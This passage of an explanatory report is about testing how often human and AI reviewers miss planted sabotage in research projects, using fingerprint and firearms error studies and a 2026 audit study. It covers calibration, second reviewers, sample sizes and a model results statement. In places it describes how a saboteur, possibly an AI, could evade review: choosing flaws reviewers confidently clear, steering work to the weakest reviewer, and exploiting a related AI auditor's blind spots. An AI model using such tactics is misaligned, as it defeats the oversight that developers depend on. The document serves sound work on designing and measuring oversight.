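| Guilty suspects matched | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Innocent suspects matched | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Correct "no match" answers | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

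The method increased overconfidence. People chose a filler in about half of the trials, so they received plenty of feedback, but their calibration did not improve over time. Rath and colleagues suggest that the extra prints made the task harder and that the hard-easy effect outweighed any benefit from feedback.

The fillers did protect innocent suspects by drawing many of the wrong choices. Among undergraduates who were more than 90% confident, matches to the suspect were correct 92.6% of the time with fillers and 75.3% without. Overconfidence could still rise because that figure also counts people who confidently chose a filler when no print matched.

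All the participants were mock examiners. Nearly half of the forensic students had no fingerprint training, only two had worked as fingerprint examiners, and nobody was allowed to answer "inconclusive". Professionals might react differently. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that showing reviewers one suspect AI project among several honest ones will make them more realistic about their own accuracy.

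Rath and colleagues see more promise in an untested alternative, in which a go-between gives the examiner the real pair of prints and a separate mock pair with a known answer. The examiner judges each pair independently, so the mock pair doesn't make the real comparison harder. The equivalent for AI work would be to give reviewers a hidden planted case or honest control alongside each real project. The feedback should include the reviewer's own rating, because "You rated this project 10% and it was sabotaged" teaches reviewers more about their confidence than a list of the flaws they missed.

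### Collecting confidence in a test

Testers can measure all three kinds of overconfidence with a few questions. Before the test, they ask reviewers to estimate the share of sabotaged projects that human review misses. After each project, they ask how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that someone planted a flaw, and how likely each suspected flaw is to be real and deliberate. At the end, before sharing any results, testers ask reviewers to estimate their own miss rate and the average colleague's.

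Reviewers should rate their confidence as a probability, because a scale from "not confident" to "very confident" can't be checked against the truth. Testers should also avoid asking how confident reviewers are in their verdict, because 90% could then mean 90% sure of sabotage or 90% sure of honesty.

Reviewers also need to know roughly how common sabotage is in the test, because a sensible rating depends on it. Evidence that justifies a 60% rating when half of the projects contain sabotage would justify only about 1.5% if one in a hundred did, by the same odds calculation as for flags. A laboratory therefore can't reuse a cut-off such as 30% from the test in ordinary work, which is another reason to rank projects instead.

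Measuring calibration takes many ratings. Among 14 auditors who completed at least three audits, individual Brier scores ranged from 0.184 to 0.388, but Shenoy and colleagues warn against treating the highest and lowest scores as reliable estimates of skill. A laboratory should first check calibration for its reviewers as a group, and judge individuals only after each has rated dozens of cases.

### Choosing what gets a second look

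Before a laboratory uses reviewers' confidence to decide which assignments to recheck, it should test whether this works better than choosing at random. The auditors' ratings would have failed that test. The auditors rated 57 assignments less than 50% likely to be sabotaged, but 25 of these were. Rechecking only the 34 rated from 30% to 49% would have covered 15 of the 25 misses. That is 60% of the misses for 60% of the rechecks, about what random selection would achieve. Rechecking only the 22 most suspicious assignments would have covered 12 sabotaged ones, while a random 22 would have covered between 11 and 12 on average.

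Better ratings would make a large difference. In this invented test, reviewers cleared 130 projects:

| Rating of cleared project | Planted cases | Honest controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 10 | 60 |
| 20–49% | 30 | 30 |

Rechecking the second row covers 75% of the missed sabotage but only a third of the honest clearances. Nearly all ordinary work is honest, so the laboratory would recheck roughly a third of what its reviewers clear. Rechecking the same number at random would cover only a third of the misses. The laboratory should pick the cut-off using half the test cases and confirm the benefit on the other half, because a cut-off chosen to fit one set of results usually performs better on those results than on new ones.

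A quarter of the missed sabotage is in projects that reviewers confidently cleared. A saboteur would aim for flaws that reviewers miss in this way, so a random sample of confidently cleared projects should always get a second review.

Reviewers may also lower their ratings if they learn that expressing doubt creates more work for them. Giving the recheck to someone else removes part of that incentive. A specific suspected flaw should trigger its own check, even when the reviewer thinks the project is probably honest. For example, if an experiment left out a condition, rerunning it with that condition included can show whether the conclusion changes, without anyone first having to decide whether the omission was deliberate.

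## Second reviewers, sample size and reporting the miss rate

Some flaws are hard for everyone to find, so a second reviewer is usually more likely than average to miss sabotage that the first one missed. Reviewers in the 2026 audit study missed 45% of sabotaged projects. If two reviewers' misses were independent, both would miss about 20% of sabotaged projects (45% of 45%), but the real figure would usually be higher.

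Suppose half of the planted flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 80%. One reviewer misses 45% of the flaws on average. Two reviewers working separately both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 64% of the hard ones, which averages 32.5%. Each additional reviewer helps less, because nearly all the remaining flaws are hard.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if errors are independent | All miss, with easy and hard flaws |
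|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% |
| 5 | 2% | 16% |

If m is the average miss rate and ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' misses on the same case, then

chance that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

When ρ is 0, the errors are independent. When ρ is 1, both reviewers miss exactly the same projects, so the second adds nothing. In the example, ρ is about 0.5.

These figures assume that the laboratory stops a project if either reviewer flags it, a rule that also increases false alarms. Two reviewers who each flag 35% of honest projects would together flag about 58% if their false alarms were independent. Requiring both reviewers to flag a project would reduce false alarms, but in the example it would raise the miss rate from 45% to 57.5%.

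### Mistakes that fingerprint examiners share

The 2011 fingerprint study gave each pair of prints to about 23 examiners, so it shows how often two examiners would make the same mistake. No two examiners made the same false match, and on five of the six falsely matched pairs, a large majority correctly decided that the prints came from different fingers. Ulery and colleagues conclude that an independent second examination would have caught every false match, although six errors is a small sample.

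Wrong exclusions overlapped more. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.35% of the same-finger pairs they received. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair 0.85% of the time, about three times the 0.29% expected if their errors were independent. A second examiner would still have caught about 84% of the wrong exclusions. But on one pair with a badly distorted reference print, 15 of 18 examiners made the wrong exclusion, so a second opinion would rarely have helped.

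A laboratory can make nearly the same calculation from its own test. If n reviewers judge a planted case and k of them miss it, the share of possible pairs of reviewers who both missed it is

k(k − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

This gives (15 × 14) ÷ (18 × 17), or 69%, for the distorted print, and zero for a case that only one reviewer missed. The average over all planted cases is the miss rate for two reviewers.

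The later fingerprint study had a similar result. According to *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, other examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions and none of the false matches.

Different examiners can also make the same false match. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a 2023 commercial test in which three bullets came from one gun and the reference bullets from another. Between 51 and 57 of 280 examiners wrongly matched each of the three to the reference bullets. Some of these shared errors may come from the materials, since the bullets in some test kits had clearer marks than those in others. One examiner's false match was checked by a colleague, who knew the first examiner's conclusion and agreed with it. In a European study of firearms casework, the odds that a second examiner disagreed were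 five times higher when that examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion.

How much two reviewers' misses overlap depends on the reviewers as well as the evidence. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute differences in fingerprint examiners' conclusions partly to the images and partly to each examiner's own threshold for deciding. *Factors associated with latent fingerprint exclusion determinations* (2017) reports that wrong exclusions were more likely on some images and by some examiners, but were spread widely across both. Two reviewers who both need strong evidence before they object will tend to miss the same sabotage, even if they never discuss it.

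### The same examiner, seven months later

A laboratory with few experts might ask the original reviewer to look again. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, tested this by giving 72 of the original examiners 25 of their old pairs after about seven months, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. None of the four false matches they retested recurred. The wrong exclusions had mixed outcomes:

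| Second answer on a pair first wrongly excluded | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong exclusion again | 68 | 30% |
| Inconclusive | 97 | 43% |
| No value | 14 | 6% |
| Correct identification | 47 | 21% |

Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated only 19% of the wrong exclusions. Examiners prone to wrong exclusions made a disproportionate share of them, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to do better. If every exclusion were checked again, the group's miss rate would fall from 8.8% to 2.7% with the same examiner, and to 1.7% with a different examiner who didn't know the first answer. If the two examiners' errors were independent, it would fall to 0.8%.

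In those estimates, an error counts as caught whenever the second answer is anything other than an exclusion. That makes sense for fingerprints, because a disagreement leads to further work. In sabotage review, if a laboratory lets work go ahead unless someone objects, a second answer of "not sure" doesn't stop it. Only 21% of the repeated comparisons ended in the right answer, so such a laboratory would gain much less from a second look than the fall to 2.7% suggests.

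Examiners also made new mistakes on the retest, wrongly excluding 24 of the 792 same-finger pairs that they had not wrongly excluded the first time. A second verdict should therefore be added to the first, not replace it. Reviewers may also remember a research project better than a fingerprint, which would make them more likely to repeat a mistake, though nobody has tested this.

### What several audits could find together

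Shenoy and colleagues combined the reports of auditors who worked on the same sabotaged project. For each flaw, they kept the best grade any report in the group earned, with half credit for a partial diagnosis. The last column below shows roughly what independent audits would have scored.

| Human audits combined | Credit for major flaws | If audits were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 25% |
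| 2 | 37.9% | 44% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 58% |
| All available (3 to 6) | 50.0% | – |

Each extra audit found more flaws, but fewer than independent audits would have. Even with all the reports combined, the human auditors missed 16 of the 33 planted flaws entirely, including eight major ones. Each project had only three to six audits, so a larger group might have found some of these, but a laboratory is unlikely to assign more than six people to one project.

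On the two attacks the saboteur had rated hardest to catch, no human or AI auditor identified any flaw, even partially. Auditors were no less suspicious of those projects overall, but two attacks are too few to show whether this holds in general. If a saboteur used only attacks like these, a second reviewer would have little chance of explaining what was wrong.

The pooled scores apply only if someone can tell the correct diagnosis from the wrong ones. Shenoy and colleagues could do this because they had the list of planted flaws. Only about a quarter of the auditors' suggestions on sabotaged projects were right, and the auditors' confidence hardly helped to identify them. A laboratory would typically get about nine suggestions from two audits, two or three of them correct. It could repair each suspected flaw and rerun the experiment, but that could mean nine reruns per project, and on an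 honest project none of them would reveal sabotage. The 37.9% is therefore an upper limit on how useful two auditors' diagnoses would be in practice.

Voting is a poor way to choose between reviewers' verdicts. *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2020) presents combined judgements as a protection against rare and random errors, but missing a subtle flaw is neither rare nor random. When most reviewers are wrong, voting can raise the error rate. *Correction* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2023) gives novices' false positive rate for fingerprints as 60% for individuals and 71% for groups of three. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study with 45 cases in which an examiner declared a match although the consensus was exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. If one reviewer in five describes a specific flaw, the laboratory should test that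 flaw instead of letting the four who saw nothing outvote that reviewer.

Several short audits may be better than one long one. Three separate reports written after 30 minutes earned a combined 39.0% of the credit for major flaws, compared with 25.2% for one 90-minute report. The comparison favours the short audits somewhat, because it leaves out the time auditors spent writing reports and again assumes that someone can select the right diagnoses. The auditors also knew they had 90 minutes and may have planned their first half hour differently from someone who had only 30.

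### Pairing a person with an AI auditor

A laboratory could also make an AI model the second reviewer. Shenoy and colleagues combined reports from different pairs in the same way, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

| Pair of reports | Credit for major flaws |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 37.9% |
| Human and Astra | 44.6% |
| Two from Astra | 47.1% |
| Human and Fable 5.1 | 52.0% |
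| Two from Fable 5.1 | 55.9% |
| Sol and either Astra or Fable 5.1 | 56.6% |

Replacing one of two human auditors with Fable 5.1 raised the score by 14 percentage points, and replacing the other raised it by only four more. The humans had already read AI audits by an older model, so they were less independent of AI than the table suggests. The AI auditors, however, couldn't run experiments.

The pairs that scored best contained no people, but human reviewers fully identified one flaw that no AI auditor found even partially. Sol fully identified two that no human fully identified. Even with every human and AI report combined, 13 of the 33 flaws lacked a full diagnosis. The test covered only ten research questions, so the ranking of the pairs could easily change in another test.

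An AI auditor has a further drawback if the suspected saboteur is also an AI system. Shenoy and colleagues point out that developers must be able to trust the auditor, or design the review so that it remains safe if they can't. The saboteur in their test was a person, but a model might know the weaknesses of a closely related auditor better than a person does. A laboratory should therefore test the auditor against a related model acting as saboteur before relying on it.

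### How many planted cases a test needs

Reviewers who catch every planted case may still have a miss rate above zero. Suppose they catch all 59 cases in a test. If their true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. For a test with no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of planted cases.

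When there are some misses, a common formula for the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

where p is the observed miss rate. For the 25 misses in 55 assignments in the 2026 study, this gives 45% ± 13 percentage points, or a range from about 32% to 59%. The formula is unreliable when there are very few misses, and with none it gives a width of zero, so the previous method is better for those results.

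| What the laboratory wants to show | Independent planted cases needed |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10%, with no misses | 29 |
| Miss rate below 5%, with no misses | 59 |
| Miss rate below 5%, with one miss | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with no misses | 299 |
| A miss rate near 45%, to within 10 points | about 95 |
| A miss rate near 45%, to within 5 points | about 380 |

The numbers apply separately to each group the laboratory wants to report. If 60 planted cases are split evenly between easy, medium and hard flaws, only 20 cases test the hard flaws, and even a perfect score would only show that the miss rate for them is below about 14%. False-alarm rates need enough honest controls for the same reason.

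### Why repeated cases and reviewers count for less

All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. But the 55 assignments in the audit study came from only 12 sabotaged projects, all by one saboteur. If five people miss the same obscure flaw, their answers are better evidence about that flaw than about sabotage in general. The fingerprint studies reuse cases even more heavily. To and Cuellar note that the 2,830 answers on same-finger pairs in the later study concern only 149 pairs.

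If each case goes to r reviewers and their misses have correlation ρ, a rough correction is

effective number of cases = total reviews ÷ [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

With 55 reviews of 12 projects, r averages 4.6. If ρ were 0.5, as in the example with easy and hard flaws, the 55 reviews would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 24% to 67%. The true correlation in that study could be lower or higher.

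The same reviewer can also appear more than once in the data, and a careless one who judges ten projects may miss the flaw in several. The bootstrap can account for both kinds of repetition. The testers draw projects and reviewers at random from their own data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. For the human auditors' AUROC of 0.59, Shenoy and colleagues got an interval from 0.46 to 0.71 when they redrew only the research questions, and from 0.37 to 0.77 when they also redrew the auditors. The wider interval includes performance well below chance. Neither interval accounts for having only one saboteur, because no calculation can show how a different saboteur would have behaved.

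Monson and colleagues had the same problem with firearms examiners, whose error rates clearly differed. The usual intervals assume one error rate for everyone, so they rejected those and used a model that gives each examiner an individual rate. Ten people made all 20 false matches with bullets. Treating every comparison as independent would give an interval of about 0.4% to 1.1% for that error rate, while their model gives 0.3% to 1.4%. Misses were spread over 27 people, and their interval widened proportionally less, from about 2.1%–3.9% to 1.9%–4.3%.

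Concentrated errors also make the average misleading. Suppose ten reviewers each judge 20 planted cases, and nine of them miss two cases each while the tenth misses 16. The team's miss rate is 34 ÷ 200, or 17%, but nine reviewers have a miss rate of 10% and the tenth has one of 80%. The average predicts how much sabotage gets through if the laboratory assigns work at random. But a saboteur that can steer its work to the tenth reviewer would face a miss rate of 80%.

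Smaller differences between reviewers may be due to chance. In the 2011 study, each examiner wrongly excluded between 0% and 34% of the same-finger pairs they compared. When Ulery and colleagues simulated a test in which everyone had the same error rate, chance alone reproduced much of this spread. In the example, a reviewer who misses two of 20 cases has a 95% interval of about 1% to 32%, and one who misses 16 has an interval of 56% to 94%, so the gap between them is almost certainly real, but a ranking of the other nine reviewers would mean little.

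### A plan for a team of 20

Suppose a laboratory can afford 120 reviews of planted cases and the same number of honest controls. It could use many cases once each or fewer cases several times. If the miss rate is 45% and ρ is 0.5, the margins are:

| Planted cases | Reviewers per case | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | ± 9 points |
| 60 | 2 | ± 11 points |
| 30 | 4 | ± 14 points |

With one reviewer per case, the laboratory would get the most precise miss rate but couldn't measure how often two people miss the same flaw. Two reviewers per case is a reasonable compromise, and the plan then has six steps:

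1. The testers make a planted version and an honest version of each of 60 finished projects. They divide the planted flaws equally between easy, medium and hard, and leave ordinary mistakes in some of the projects.
2. They draw 20 reviewers at random. Each reviews 12 projects, of which between four and eight contain a planted flaw, and nobody sees both versions of a project.
3. Software sends each version to two randomly chosen reviewers, who work separately. Pairings vary, so that one weak pair can't distort the result.
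4. Before the test, the testers write down what counts as a flag, how they will treat "not sure" and missing answers, and how they will calculate the intervals.
5. Reviewers have 90 minutes per project, so the whole team spends 360 hours.
6. The testers calculate the miss rate for single reviewers and for pairs, and publish the anonymised answers with project and reviewer numbers so that others can repeat the calculation.

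Making 60 planted cases takes a lot of work. A laboratory that can make only 20 should still run the test, but it should expect a wide interval and avoid comparing small groups.

Khan and Carriquiry object that many black-box studies meet the recommended design criteria but then present their results as the error rate of a whole discipline. A laboratory can avoid this by stating, next to the numbers, who took part and which flaws they were tested on. The figures in this example statement are invented, and its intervals account for projects and reviewers that appear more than once.

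> **Result of the sabotage-review test**
>
> *Reviewers and conditions.* We drew 20 of our 26 regular reviewers at random, and all 20 completed the test. They knew it was a test and that about half of the projects contained sabotage. They had 90 minutes per project and could run code and use our standard AI assistant, whose version we list with the data. They saw no earlier approvals or monitor scores.
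>
> *Cases.* We used 60 small machine-learning experiments, each in a planted and an honest version. The planted flaws were coding errors, altered data or analysis, and missing experimental conditions. People devised 40 of the flaws and an AI system devised 20.
>
> *Treatment of "not sure".* We count "not sure" as a clearance because, under our policy, work goes ahead unless a reviewer objects.
>
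> | Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Planted cases that one reviewer missed | 54 of 120 | 45% | 32–58% |
> | Planted cases that both reviewers missed | 20 of 60 | 33% | 20–47% |
> | Honest controls that one reviewer flagged | 24 of 120 | 20% | 10–31% |
> | Honest controls that at least one of two reviewers flagged | 18 of 60 | 30% | 17–43% |
>
> Reviewers missed 20% of the easy flaws, 45% of the medium ones and 70% of the hard ones. They answered "not sure" on 12 planted cases and 15 honest controls. If we had held that work for a further check, the miss rate for one reviewer would have been 35% and the false-alarm rate 33%.
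>
> *Limits.* These rates apply to our reviewers and to flaws like the ones we planted. We expect reviewers to miss more in ordinary work, where sabotage is rarer and nobody has announced a test. They would also miss more if a saboteur chose only hard flaws. No reviewer judged more than eight planted cases, so we don't report individual miss rates.
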